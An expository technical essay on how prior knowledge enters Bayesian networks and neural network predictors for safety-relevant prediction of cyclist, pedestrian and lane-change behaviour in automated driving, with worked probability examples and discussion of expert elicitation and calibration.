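# Prior knowledge in neural network predictors and probabilistic models for safety-relevant context prediction

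## Context prediction and prior knowledge

Context prediction means estimating the circumstances a system will soon encounter, based on its observations so far. Automated cars, warehouse robots and other machines that can hurt people depend on it. For example, when a car follows a cyclist toward an intersection, the cyclist may ride straight on or turn left into the car's path. Whether the car can safely overtake depends on where the cyclist will be a moment later, which no sensor can measure.

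Pool, Kooij and Gavrila (2021), in *Crafted vs. Learned Representations in Predictive Models*, studied this case with 51 recordings from a vehicle that followed a cyclist towards an intersection. They aimed to predict the cyclist's position on the ground one second ahead, as a probability distribution. As a first guess, they set the cyclist's speed at 18 km/h (5 metres per second), both for riding straight on and for turning left at an angle of 45 degrees. At that speed and angle, a cyclist who turns is about 3.5 metres further left after one second than one who rides straight on, which is roughly the width of a traffic lane.

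A wrong prediction can lead to a collision if the cyclist turns unexpectedly, or to needless braking if a predicted turn never happens. A collision is far worse, so the predicted probability of a turn matters more than which outcome is most likely. Suppose that a collision is 1,000 times as bad as needless braking, and that every turn during an overtaking manoeuvre ends in a collision. The car should then brake whenever the probability of a turn exceeds 0.1%. Whether a predictor puts that probability at 1% or 0.01%, the cyclist will probably ride on, but the car should brake in the first case and overtake in the second. If the true probability is 1%, a car that relies on the overconfident prediction of 0.01% will collide, on average, in one of every hundred such manoeuvres.

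### From context-aware phones to runtime risk

The vocabulary of context prediction comes from pervasive computing, a field whose researchers wanted phones, rooms and appliances to adapt to their users. *Situation awareness in pervasive computing systems* (Boytsov, 2017) defines context broadly, as information of possible interest to the system, often including location, time, activity and surroundings. Safety work requires a narrower definition, in which context means the circumstances outside a system that affect whether its next action is safe, such as other road users, road layout and weather. Context prediction uses present and past observations to estimate a future context, or the probability of each possible one.

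Mayrhofer's *An Architecture for Context Prediction* (2004) set out an early general framework that gave applications both the current context and a predicted one. Most of the uses researchers had in mind were harmless. Zaslavsky's *Services for Context Prediction and Proactive Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Environments* lists starting the air conditioning before someone comes home and holding back a large message until the phone has better reception. It mentions accident prevention in one sentence, under early warnings. He lists neural networks alongside Bayesian networks (graphs of named variables with stated probabilistic dependencies), Markov chains and rule-based expert systems as prediction methods. Bayesian networks are the only method he faults for needing more training data.

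*Structured Context Prediction*, by Meiners, Zaplata and Lamersdorf, notes that Mayrhofer's approach used almost no knowledge of the application domain, and that Mayrhofer himself recommended adding it later. Meiners and colleagues made using such knowledge a principle of their system. A developer specifies in advance which variables each prediction depends on. For example, a phone's future use depends on the time of day, the owner's position, the number of missed calls and recent use. Meiners and colleagues argue that this knowledge narrows the prediction task and so makes accuracy and efficiency easier to achieve. However, it requires more work from the developer than Mayrhofer's design, which was meant to keep that work low.

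A prediction is safety-relevant when a system chooses its action based on it and a wrong value can lead to harm, rather than just an inconvenience such as a flat phone battery. Safety engineers have traditionally avoided relying on such predictions by assuming the worst case. For example, they assume that a person near a robot will step in front of it, so the robot slows down for everyone. Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute, wants to replace these fixed assumptions with an assessment of the current situation, made while the machine is running. Its researchers use causal Bayesian networks to represent the joint probability of all the variables that affect risk, and have applied the method with Hitachi to mobile robots that share warehouses with human workers. This keeps the machine from overestimating every risk, but safety now depends on the prediction, so an error that would have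 been harmless under the worst-case assumption can injure someone.

Context also affects how far engineers can trust the machine's components. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides a system's intended operating conditions into situations, for example by weather and lighting, and estimates how often a learned component fails in each. A single overall failure rate would not show that a camera-based detector is more likely to fail in heavy rain than on a clear day.

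### What counts as prior knowledge

Prior knowledge is anything people know about a problem apart from the training data. In the cyclist example, there are several kinds, and designers cannot rely on all of them equally.

Physical laws are the most reliable form of prior knowledge for context prediction. A bicycle moves continuously, so its position in the next video frame is close to its current position plus its velocity multiplied by the time between frames. Traffic rules are less reliable because people sometimes break them. For example, cyclists should signal before turning left, but some do not. A model should therefore treat this rule as a tendency, since a model that assumes every cyclist follows it will fail when one turns without signalling.

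A base rate is the frequency of an event in a population before anyone looks at the individual case. For example, one cyclist in ten might turn left at a given junction. Causal relations also concern what brings an event about. A car closing in from behind makes a left turn dangerous, which gives the cyclist a reason to signal first or to wait. Pool and colleagues use this relation to sort their recordings. In critical situations, they count a left turn with a raised arm as normal and a left turn without one as anomalous. The direction of causation matters too. Cyclists raise an arm because they intend to turn, and raising it does not cause the bicycle to turn. If cyclists in a town stop signalling, a raised arm becomes a poor guide to who will turn, but the share who turn left stays the same.

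Expert judgement supplies values that nobody has measured. In one version of their probabilistic model, Pool and colleagues set the starting values by hand, including a 1% chance per frame that the cyclist's arm switches between raised and lowered. At 16 frames per second, this means the arm would stay raised for about six seconds on average. Anyone who cycles could question this figure, but in this case training adjusts it afterwards.

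Any of these kinds of knowledge can be wrong or too crude. *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (Iberraken and Adouane, 2023), a survey of control methods, lists modelling errors and simplifications among the main reasons automated vehicles are hard to validate.

### Bayes' rule and the posterior predictive

Probability theory has a standard way of combining prior knowledge with data. Write h for a hypothesis and D for the data. Bayes' rule is:

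p(h | D) = p(D | h) × p(h) / p(D)

The prior, p(h), is the probability of the hypothesis before the data are observed. The likelihood, p(D | h), is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the data are observed. Dividing by p(D), the probability of the data averaged over all the hypotheses, makes the posterior probabilities of the hypotheses add up to one.

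An invented example illustrates the rule. One cyclist in ten turns left at a junction; 60% of those who turn raise an arm first, and 1% of those who ride on raise an arm for some other reason. If a cyclist raises an arm, the probability of a turn is 0.1 × 0.6 divided by (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.01), or 87%. If only one cyclist in a hundred turned at this junction, the probability of a turn after a raised arm would be 38%. Where one in ten turns, a cyclist who does not raise an arm still has a 4% chance of turning, forty times the braking threshold in the earlier example.

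That calculation took the frequencies as given. In practice they are parameters that someone must estimate, and the estimate may rest on little data. Write θ for the parameters, x for the present observation and y for the future event. The posterior predictive is:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) × p(θ | D) dθ

The model averages the predictions from every possible parameter setting, weighting each by that setting's posterior probability, so no single setting has to be right.

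Suppose the share of cyclists who turn left at a new junction is unknown. An engineer who knows similar junctions chooses a prior worth ten imaginary cyclists, one of whom turned left, which is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9. Twenty real cyclists then pass and none turns left. The posterior predictive probability that the next one turns left is 1 in 30, or about 3.3%, because only one of the thirty real and imaginary cyclists did.

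Maximum-likelihood training does not use a prior. It selects the single parameter setting that makes the training data most probable and predicts from that setting alone. For the twenty cyclists, that setting is a turning rate of zero, and a car that relied on it would never brake. A real network rarely outputs exactly zero, but nothing in the training criterion prevents it. The prior has little effect after 2,000 cyclists, 60 of whom turned. The predicted turning rate is then 3.03% with the prior and 3.00% without it.

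Pool and colleagues use this criterion to train both their neural network and their probabilistic model. The neural network starts from random weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The models differ because people decided beforehand what each variable in the probabilistic model represents and which of its parameters stay fixed during training.

### Calibration, shift and two kinds of uncertainty

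A predictor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, if it gives each of a group of cyclists a 10% chance of turning, about one in ten of them should turn. Calibration is necessary but not sufficient for decisions such as whether to brake. If one in ten cyclists turns at a junction, a predictor that gives every cyclist there a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated, even though it does not use signals such as a raised arm. Small probabilities are also hard to check. A thousand overtaking manoeuvres would include an average of one turn at a true rate of one in 1,000, and an average of 0.1 at one in 10,000. It is therefore hard to distinguish the two rates from a thousand recordings, although the car might act differently depending on which is correct.

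Calibration also holds only for the conditions in which it was measured. It can fail under distribution shift, when the situations a system meets in use differ from those in its training data. Pool and colleagues studied cyclists who approached at a steady pace with no other traffic nearby, and who were told whether to raise an arm and whether to turn. A busy street with a bus at the kerb is a different situation. A simpler shift is a change in how often cyclists turn. If the predictor in the invented example is moved from the junction where one cyclist in ten turns to one where one in a hundred does, the correct probability of a turn after a raised arm drops from 87% to 38%, even though every cyclist signals exactly as before.

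A predicted probability can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance and remains however much data the predictor is built on, as when a cyclist has not yet decided which way to go. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, so more data or better prior knowledge reduces it. A turning rate of 10% estimated from ten cyclists gives the same prediction for the next cyclist as one estimated from ten thousand, but an engineer should be much more willing to revise the estimate based on ten.

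Herd and colleagues report this second kind of uncertainty as a separate number. For each situation, they compute the share of uncertainty as W / (n + W), where n is the number of observations and W is the weight of the prior, counted in imaginary observations. With the weight of ten from the junction example, the share starts at 100% and falls to 33% after twenty cyclists and 0.5% after 2,000. An engineer can then see when a component's good record in a situation such as night-time rain is based on only a few cases. The number measures only uncertainty about the rate within each situation. It would stay low even if someone had defined the situations badly, for example by grouping drizzle with cloudbursts.

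Whether uncertainty is due to chance or ignorance depends on what the system observes. A cyclist's left turn is largely random for a car that tracks only the cyclist's position, but a car that also detects the cyclist's raised arm can predict some of these turns.

### The claim that networks ignore prior knowledge

Published work comes close to the common claim that neural networks are unsuited to safety-relevant prediction because they ignore prior knowledge, but states it less flatly. Iberraken and Adouane describe model-based methods as the ones that incorporate a physical understanding of the system, and data-driven methods as the choice where a model is unavailable or hard to build. They write that AI has difficulty guaranteeing functional safety in end-to-end driving, in which a single network turns camera images into steering commands, mainly because of the black-box problem. This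 objection is about opacity and does not establish that networks lack prior knowledge, since a network could embody a great deal of knowledge and still be unreadable. Iberraken and Adouane also class Bayesian networks as AI, so their distinction is not between neural networks and probabilistic models.

Pool and colleagues distinguish models with expert knowledge explicitly built into their internal state from models that learn their internal state from data. They too regard the opacity of learned models as a disadvantage in safety-critical work, but they also argue that a hand-built representation is an abstraction of the real world and may leave out useful information that the data contain. Herd and colleagues, who favour Bayesian methods, concede that a Bayesian network covering all the relevant dependencies of a whole system is particularly difficult to build and maintain. This difficulty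 limits the benefit of being able to encode knowledge explicitly.

The claim also runs together three assertions that can be true or false independently:

- Developers do not give networks the knowledge. This is about ordinary practice, and looking at how people design and train networks settles it.
- Networks cannot take the knowledge in. This is about what is possible, and one method that reliably puts a stated rule or probability into a network is enough to refute it as a general statement.
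- Networks do not work the knowledge out from data. This is about what training achieves, so it needs experiments, and the result may depend on how many examples the network had and of what.

Neural networks are usually trained without explicit prior knowledge, but that alone does not show that they are unsuitable. If a network can learn from examples what an engineer would otherwise have written down, leaving that knowledge out does little harm. If networks can incorporate the knowledge, leaving it out is a fault in a particular design, which a developer can correct. The case against networks is therefore strongest where data are scarce, as at the junction with twenty cyclists rather than the one with 2,000. Recordings of a cyclist swerving left without a signal, in front of an overtaking car, are much harder to collect than recordings of cyclists riding straight on, and a network that predicts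 riding straight on well may have learned very little about such swerves.

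## Building a probabilistic model from what is known

Engineers who build a probabilistic model first name its variables, decide which depend on which, and set the probabilities from expert judgement or past records. They then update those probabilities with data and compute the prediction. Every step before this update brings prior knowledge into the model and can also introduce mistakes. A small example is a car approaching a pedestrian standing at the kerb.

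### Variables and dependencies

The model predicts whether the pedestrian steps into the road within the next second. Each variable needs to be defined precisely enough that two people watching the same recording would agree on its value. The model can therefore include whether the pedestrian is looking at a phone, but not whether the pedestrian is careless.

The engineer then draws an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences, for example from looking at a phone to stepping out. If no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point, the drawing can serve as a Bayesian network. The probability of any complete situation is then a product with one factor per variable, where the parents of a variable are those with an arrow into it:

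p(X₁, …, Xₙ) = p(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × p(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

Each factor is a table with a row for every combination of the parents' values. If stepping out depends only on the phone, the table has two rows. If stepping out also depends on whether the pedestrian has seen the car and whether a bus is waiting across the road, the table has eight rows, and with ten yes-or-no parents it has 1,024. Somebody has to supply a probability for every row. Recordings of 50 pedestrians would average about six pedestrians per row in the eight-row table, and a rare combination might not occur at all.

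Leaving arrows out keeps the tables small, but each missing arrow is also an assumption. In the earlier junction example, one cyclist in ten turns left, and 60% of those who turn raise an arm, as do 1% of those who ride on. Suppose that everyone who raises an arm also looks over a shoulder, and that nobody else does. The look adds no information, so the probability of a turn after both signals is still 87%. A network with arrows from turning to each signal, but none between the signals, counts the same evidence twice and gives 99.8%. For cyclists who do neither, it gives a 1.8% probability of turning instead of the correct 4.3%, so it underestimates the unannounced turns that a driver most needs to expect.

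### From an estimate to a prediction

The simplest pedestrian model has no parents at all and asks only how often people at this kerb step out. Suppose experts put the chance at 2% and give their estimate the weight of 100 observations. As a prior, this is a Beta distribution with parameters 2 and 98. Its density is proportional to

θ × (1 − θ)⁹⁷

where θ is the unknown rate. The developers then observe 50 pedestrians, and none of them steps out. If the rate is θ, the probability of that record is (1 − θ)⁵⁰. Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, which gives θ × (1 − θ)¹⁴⁷, the shape of a Beta distribution with parameters 2 and 148. The probability that the next pedestrian steps out is the mean of this distribution, 2/150, or about 1.3%.

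Maximum likelihood gives 0/50, or zero, as it did for the twenty cyclists at the junction. But 50 uneventful observations are weak evidence that the rate is zero. If the true rate were 2%, 36% of samples of 50 would still contain nobody who stepped out. With the prior, the observations lower the estimate by a third, but not to zero. They also reduce the chance that the true rate exceeds 5% from 3.9% to 0.4%.

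The same arithmetic can keep the data from correcting a bad estimate. Suppose the experts had been too optimistic and far too sure, and had chosen Beta(2, 998), a rate of 0.2% with the weight of 1,000 observations. The true rate is 5%, and 10 of 200 observed pedestrians step out. Maximum likelihood now gives the correct 5%, while the posterior mean is 12/1,200, or 1%. A car that slows down only when the probability exceeds 2% would not slow down for these pedestrians. Most of the error comes from the prior's excessive weight. An equally optimistic prior with the weight of 100 observations would have given 3.4%. With the heavier prior, it takes about 3,800 observations at the true rate for the estimate to reach 4%.

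An engineer can catch this error by comparing the prior with the data before combining them. Under Beta(2, 998), the probability of ten or more events in 200 observations is less than one in a million, so the experts were almost certainly wrong. But this check needs data, and Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2021) point out in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* that some applications will have hardly any. Their example is a company that wants to know the probability that its new security system will fail. A single break-in would barely change the estimate, and the company would then modify the system, so the old prior might no longer apply. Decisions about such rare and serious events depend almost entirely on the prior.

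### Asking experts for probabilities

Few experts on pedestrians think in Beta distributions, so a facilitator has to ask questions they can answer. Facilitators commonly ask for one rate that the true rate is equally likely to be above or below, and another that it has only a 5% chance of exceeding. Answers of 1.7% and 4.7% correspond to Beta(2, 98). An expert could just as easily answer 0.17% and 0.47%, which correspond to the disastrous Beta(2, 998).

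Falconer and colleagues review several alternatives for people who know little statistics. In one, the expert chooses between winning a prize if the event happens and winning it if a spun wheel stops on its grey part. The facilitator resizes the grey part until the expert has no preference, and the grey share of the wheel is then the expert's probability for the event. In another, experts estimate things they can observe, such as how many of the next 100 pedestrians will step out, and the parameters are inferred from their answers. Experts then don't have to think about abstract parameters, but the method takes more time and analysis.

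None of these methods removes the faults of human judgement. Falconer and colleagues report that when researchers asked experts for 95% intervals, as few as 65% of the intervals contained the true value. Such overconfidence gives a Beta prior too much weight. An expert who has just investigated an accident tends to overestimate how often such accidents happen, and experts' estimates shift towards a figure the facilitator mentions beforehand. Experts also tend to judge a case by how well it fits a type and to forget how common the type is, which is a serious fault here because the prior often has to supply that base rate. An analyst can compare an expert's earlier estimates with the true values to measure the expert's bias and correct for it, but for rare events there may be no such record.

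Using several experts makes the result depend less on one person's biases, but the experts must then agree on an answer or someone must combine their answers. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) compared ways of doing this with three experts. For one parameter, one expert gave a vague distribution around the middle, another favoured values below 0.5 and the third favoured values above it. The third expert also gave narrower distributions than the others in many cases, which could mean better knowledge or overconfidence. In SHELF, a facilitator leads the experts through a discussion to a shared distribution, and the results tended to be narrower than weighted averages of the individual answers. A narrower distribution has more influence on the prediction, even though the experts' agreement adds no new evidence.

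Experts who agree from the outset provide less evidence than their number suggests. According to *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023), studies have found strong correlations between experts' judgements, although common formulas for combining them assume independence. If five experts have read the same accident report, adding up their weights counts that report five times. Formal workshops typically take days when the experts have to supply priors for several quantities, and a network with many tables needs many priors.

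Large disagreements between experts have no standard remedy. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a survey of practice in clinical trials, discusses dividing experts into optimists and pessimists and using a separate prior for each group, but warns that the two analyses may lead to conflicting conclusions. Suppose an optimist chooses Beta(2, 98) for the probability that a pedestrian at the kerb steps out, and a pessimist chooses Beta(10, 90). After 50 pedestrians all stay put, their predictions are 1.3% and 6.7%. An equal mixture of the two priors starts at 6% and drops to 1.5% after the same observations, which are about 30 times as probable under the optimist's prior. The mixture works well here because the observations strongly favour one prior. Without data, the car would act on 6%, an estimate that neither expert holds.

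For a whole network, developers sometimes start from verbal rules. Schubert, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Prototypical Expert-Driven Approach Towards Capability-Based Monitoring of Automated Driving Systems* for a research vehicle that monitors its own capabilities, such as decelerating or estimating its motion. Experts drew the graph by hand and wrote rules for how the quality of one part affects another. Fuzzy logic, a method of reasoning with statements that can be partly true, then converted the rules into probability tables. Schubert and colleagues recommend this approach for early development, when the design still changes often and there has not been time to take measurements. They advise against releasing a vehicle whose safety monitor depends on expert intuition.

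### How the cyclist model works

Pedestrians and cyclists change behaviour from moment to moment, so a traffic predictor also has to represent time. A dynamic Bayesian network (DBN) repeats the same variables at every time step and adds arrows from one step to the next. *Context-Based Pedestrian Path Prediction* (Kooij, Schneider and colleagues, 2014) describes a DBN for pedestrians who may stop at the kerb or keep walking. Its hidden variables, which the model has to infer, represent the pedestrian's awareness of the situation, how critical the situation is, and the layout of the surroundings. Cameras supply the evidence, such as the pedestrian's head direction and distance to the kerb.

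*Context-based path prediction for targets with switching dynamics* (Kooij, Flohr et al., 2019) extended the approach to cyclists. It began with a model that switches between modes of motion, such as riding straight on and turning left. Because such a model can detect a turn only after it has begun, the researchers made the probability of a switch depend on context. This made predictions one second ahead more accurate.

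Pool and colleagues give the full structure of the cyclist model, which has one variable for the motion mode and four yes-or-no variables for context. The table lists these variables with the starting values that an expert can set without labelled recordings.

| Hidden variable | Evidence from the sensors | Starting chance of a change per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Motion mode (straight or turning left) | Cyclist's position | 1% from straight to turning under normal turning conditions, otherwise 0 |
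| Arm is raised | Confidence score of an arm detector | 1% |
| Arm has been raised | None | Set by a fixed rule |
| Cyclist is at the intersection | Distance to the intersection | 1% |
| Situation is critical | Time until the car would overtake | 1% |

The rule for "arm has been raised" sets the variable to true as soon as the cyclist raises an arm and keeps it true from then on. The model therefore still takes the signal into account after the cyclist's hand is back on the handlebar.

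The five variables have 32 possible combinations of values, so a single table of transitions between frames would need 1,024 entries. Pool and colleagues instead use five smaller tables, in which each variable depends on only part of the previous state. This reduces the number of parameters but makes the model somewhat less realistic. For example, whether the arm is up depends only on whether it was up one frame earlier, so a cyclist in the model is as likely to raise an arm halfway along a road as just before a junction.

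The model also tracks six continuous quantities, namely the cyclist's position in two dimensions and a velocity in two dimensions for each mode. In simplified notation, the motion from one frame to the next is

hₜ = A × hₜ₋₁ + noise

where h holds the six quantities and the matrix A depends on the current mode. At the start, A simply moves the position forward at a constant velocity.

For every new frame, the model performs three calculations, which Pool and colleagues call predict, update and marginalize. In the predict step, a Kalman filter (a standard algorithm for tracking an object from noisy measurements) moves the position estimate forward for each of the four pairs of previous and current mode. The model also multiplies the probability of every previous combination of hidden values by the probability of moving from it to each new combination. In the update step, the model compares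 these predictions with the new measurements, corrects the estimated positions and raises the probability of the combinations that fit the measurements best.

With two modes, the number of possible motion histories would double at every frame without the marginalize step, reaching 65,536 after 16 frames, or one second. This step sums over the previous state and merges the four position estimates into two, one for each current mode, while preserving their overall mean and variance. This is an approximation, but it keeps the work per frame constant. To predict one second ahead, the model runs for 16 frames without the update step, since there are no future measurements. The result is a mixture of four bell-shaped distributions over the cyclist's position.

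A calculation with invented numbers shows how much context matters. Suppose the cyclist is almost certainly riding straight on, the chance of a switch to turning is 1% per frame, and a cyclist who starts to turn never goes back to riding straight. The predict step gives turning a probability of 1%. If the next measured position is 20 times as probable for a turning cyclist, the update raises this to 17%, and a second such frame raises it to 81%. If the context had put the chance of a switch at 0.01% per frame, the same two frames would have raised the probability of turning to only 4%. Context affects how quickly the estimated probability of a turn rises, but, as Pool and colleagues note, only the cyclist's position can show that a turn is under way.

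### Starting values, and turns that do not fit

Kooij and colleagues estimated the probabilities from recordings in which people had labelled the arm, the intersection, the criticality and the motion mode in every frame. The 5,744 frames in the cyclist recordings required almost 23,000 labels, many of them ambiguous. Pool and colleagues tested whether an expert's guesses could replace this labelling. The guesses included the values in the table, the 18 km/h and 45-degree turn mentioned earlier, and a typical error of about a metre in measured positions. Using the same 1% for the arm, the intersection and the criticality is clearly a convenience, since the three are unlikely to change equally often.

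Training then corrected these guesses well enough that, for this model, the labels were hardly worth the effort. Pool and colleagues measured the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density that the model gave to the cyclist's actual position, where higher is better. The trained model scored −0.2 on average when it started from expert values and −0.12 when it started from labels, while the labelled model without training scored −1.53. The average error in position was slightly smaller with the expert values, at 31 cm compared with 33 cm.

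The zero in the table is riskier than the rough guesses of 1%. If a switch to turning has a probability of exactly zero, the model's probability that the cyclist is turning stays at zero whatever positions are measured. During training, the table entries come from a softmax function, which converts arbitrary numbers into probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities can approach zero but never reach it, so the trained model does not exclude such turns completely. However, Pool and colleagues trained it only on normal behaviour, which did not include the most dangerous turn, one made without a signal in a critical situation, so the data contained no examples that would raise its probability.

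Training cannot fully correct the motion model either. One second into a left turn at 18 km/h, a cyclist is 1.4 metres from where a straight path at 45 degrees would lead if the turn has a radius of 5 metres, and 2.6 metres away if the radius is 10 metres. Training lets the model's velocity change from frame to frame, so its path can curve, but one linear rule still has to cover both wide and tight turns. The best trained version had an average error of 39 cm for turning cyclists and 23 cm for those riding straight on. To allow for the variety of turns, the model spreads its predictions too widely, which helps explain why a neural network scored better on the same recordings. Pool and colleagues suggest adding more motion modes or using nonlinear ones, but either change would require more parameters and more examples of turns.

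### Causes outside the road user

Drivers often brake for a reason that is visible before their brake lights come on, such as a queue further ahead. Suppose that drivers brake hard in 0.1% of seconds on an open road, but in 5% of seconds when approaching a queue. A predictor that uses only the speed and position of the car in front cannot distinguish the two situations until the braking starts. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 metres for every second of warning lost.

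*SINADRA* (Reich and Trapp, 2020) proposed a framework that uses this kind of knowledge in place of worst-case assumptions. Developers would build Bayesian networks of the relevant causes, check them systematically at design time for the conditions in which the vehicle will operate, and run them on board as risk monitors. *Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment* (Reich, Wellstein et al., 2021) describes an open-source implementation. The software identifies the type of situation and uses a Bayesian network to predict another road user's intention. It then generates a distribution of possible paths and assesses the risk.

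Reich and colleagues demonstrated the software by estimating the risk that the vehicle ahead brakes in CARLA, a driving simulator. Simulated drivers brake as programmed, so the demonstration shows that the whole chain of calculations can run, but not whether the network's probabilities are right for real drivers. Checking those probabilities is harder than for the cyclist model, because each additional cause enlarges the tables and some causes, such as a driver's hurry, are hard to observe.

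Another approach is to fill a large table with a formula. Talluri, Madsen and Weidl (2025), in *Enhancing Safety Standards in Automated Systems Using Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, built a DBN for cut-ins, in which a car from the next lane moves in front of the automated one. They divide sideways distance into steps of 0.1 metres and sideways speed into steps of 0.1 metres per second. That creates about a thousand combinations, far too many for an expert to judge one by one. Instead, the probability of a lane change follows a curve:

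p(lane change) = 0.062 / (0.062 + e^(8.945v)) × 3.386 / (3.386 + e^(7.313d))

Here d is the sideways distance in metres, and v is the sideways speed in metres per second, which is negative when the other car is approaching. At a distance of 0.2 metres, an approach at 0.5 metres per second gives a probability of 37%, and half that speed gives 16%. The rest of the model is less probabilistic, because it uses yes-or-no rules from an existing model of a human driver to check whether there is enough sideways clearance and whether the time to collision exceeds two seconds.

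In simulated cut-ins at 70 to 130 km/h, the DBN crashed in 9.2% of cases, compared with 25.3% for the human-driver model it extends and 10.6% for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal distance rules. At 10 to 60 km/h, the DBN crashed in 6.8% of cases, compared with 5.5% for the distance rules. The large gain over the human-driver model suggests that early evidence of a lane change is useful. The small differences from the distance rules are less informative, because Talluri and colleagues fitted the curve to cut-ins at a single pair of speeds, 100 and 60 km/h, and tested the model only in simulation. They also claim longer minimum times to collision for the DBN, but the results table lists the longer times under the human-driver model, so two columns may have been swapped.

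In all these models, people decided which variables depend on which. Pool and colleagues expect that larger models may have to learn the dependencies from data. *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving* (2026), a paper from the University of Alcalá, takes this approach to predict whether a car will change lanes to the left, to the right or not at all. Its method learns a causal structure among the driving variables, then estimates how changing one of them would affect the manoeuvre. The accuracy of these estimates depends on the learned structure, and recordings of ordinary traffic often fit several structures equally well, including some that disagree about which of two variables causes the other. Prior knowledge can settle some of these cases. An engineer who knows that drivers indicate because they intend to change lanes can fix the direction of that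 dependency before training.

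## What a trained neural network assumes when no prior is given

An engineer who knows that pedestrians at a certain kerb rarely step out can put that knowledge into a Bayesian network as a Beta distribution or a probability table entry. Standard neural network training has no step for entering such knowledge. Even so, a neural network's design and training favour some predictions over others, and these biases largely determine the output where data are scarce.

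### No entry for a stated belief

Consider a network that predicts whether a pedestrian will step out. It turns its inputs, such as position, speed and head direction, into a single number z, and then turns z into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the weights w to minimise a loss, usually the cross-entropy:

L(w) = −(1/n) × Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

Here yᵢ is 1 if pedestrian i stepped out and 0 otherwise, and the sum has one term for each recorded pedestrian. With its minus sign, the sum is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the recorded outcomes, so minimising it is maximum-likelihood training. Bayesian methods also include log p(w), the logarithm of the prior, which ordinary training leaves out. *BayesDLL* (2023), which presents a software library for Bayesian methods, describes an update rule in which each step follows the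 gradient of log p(w) as well as the gradient of the log-likelihood.

Restoring this term would not be enough, because p(w) is a distribution over weights, while knowledge about pedestrians concerns predictions, each of which depends on many weights together. A single weight has no meaning outside the network. An expert can judge the cyclist model's figure for how often an arm goes up or down, but nobody can say whether 0.3 is a plausible weight between the twelfth input and the fortieth hidden unit. Swapping two hidden units together with their weights changes no prediction, so a layer of 1,024 units can represent the same function in 1,024 factorial ways. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling such a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights also changes no prediction.

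### Weight decay as a prior

Many developers add a penalty on large weights, called weight decay, to keep the network from fitting noise. This penalty does amount to a prior. Suppose each weight has an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance σ². Taking the negative logarithm of Bayes' rule gives:

−log p(w | D) = −log p(D | w) − log p(w) + constant

−log p(w | D) = −log p(D | w) + (1 / 2σ²) × Σ wⱼ² + constant

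The second line is the summed cross-entropy plus weight decay. Training with weight decay therefore searches for the most probable weights given the data and this prior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) starts from the penalised loss and uses the same identity to derive the posterior. The trained network still predicts from a single set of weights and does not compute the posterior predictive.

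The Gaussian prior contains no information about pedestrians. Reversing the sign of every weight in the last layer, including the constant term, changes the predicted probability that a pedestrian steps out from p to 1 − p but leaves the prior density unchanged, so a network that predicts 2% is as probable as its counterpart that predicts 98%. The average prediction before any data is therefore 50%, which is unrealistically high for a pedestrian stepping in front of a car.

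In practice, developers choose the strength of the weight penalty, λ, by trying several values and keeping the one that predicts best on held-out data, rather than by stating a belief about the weights. They usually average the loss over the n training examples and add (λ/2) × Σ wⱼ², which corresponds to a prior variance of 1/(nλ) for each weight. With λ = 0.0001, the prior has a standard deviation of 1 for 10,000 examples and 0.1 for a million, whereas a genuine prior would not become narrower because more data arrived.

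### Fifty pedestrians who stay at the kerb

The simplest network for the earlier 50 pedestrians, none of whom stepped out, has one adjustable number, z, which is the same for everyone. Its loss is −log(1 − p), which is 0.0202 at p = 2% and 0.0010 at p = 0.1%. The loss keeps falling as p falls and never reaches a minimum, so training pushes p towards zero for as long as it runs.

The slope of this loss with respect to z is p, so training slows as p shrinks. After long training, p is roughly 1 / (learning rate × number of steps), where the learning rate sets the size of each step. Starting from 50% with a learning rate of 0.01, p is about 1% after 10,000 steps, 0.1% after 100,000 and 0.01% after a million. A car that brakes when p is above 0.1% would brake if the developer stopped training after 10,000 steps, but overtake if training continued for a million.

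Because the loss is an average, training on 5,000 uneventful pedestrians gives the same p as training on 50 for the same number of steps. With the earlier Beta(2, 98) prior, the extra pedestrians would lower the estimate from 1.3% to 0.04%.

Weight decay stops p from falling further, but at an arbitrary value set by the penalty strength λ. If the penalty covers z, p settles at 3.4% for λ = 0.01 and at 0.07% for λ = 0.0001, whether there are 50 pedestrians or 5,000. A developer can correct the network's base rate after training or use a Bayesian neural network, but ordinary training includes neither.

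Real recordings usually contain a few pedestrians who step out, and these keep p from falling to zero everywhere. But a full network can still push p towards zero for any group that it can distinguish and that contains no such case. For example, if none of the recorded pedestrians who stepped out was looking at a phone, the network can lower its loss by predicting a p close to zero for phone users.

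### Preferences built into every network

A learner with no preferences among functions could not generalise. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with functions that turn seven yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs, and the learner sees the correct output for 64 of them. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit those 64 outputs, and together they include every possible combination of outputs for the other 64 inputs. A learner that picks one of these functions at random does no better than chance on the unseen inputs. Trained networks do much better when the correct function is simple, so something must make them favour it.

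Some of these preferences come from the architecture, the way a network's units connect. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, which builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. This assumption suits recognizing a pedestrian's outline better than judging whether the pedestrian is on the pavement or in the road. A recurrent neural network applies the same weights at every time step, which suits laws of motion that do not change over time.

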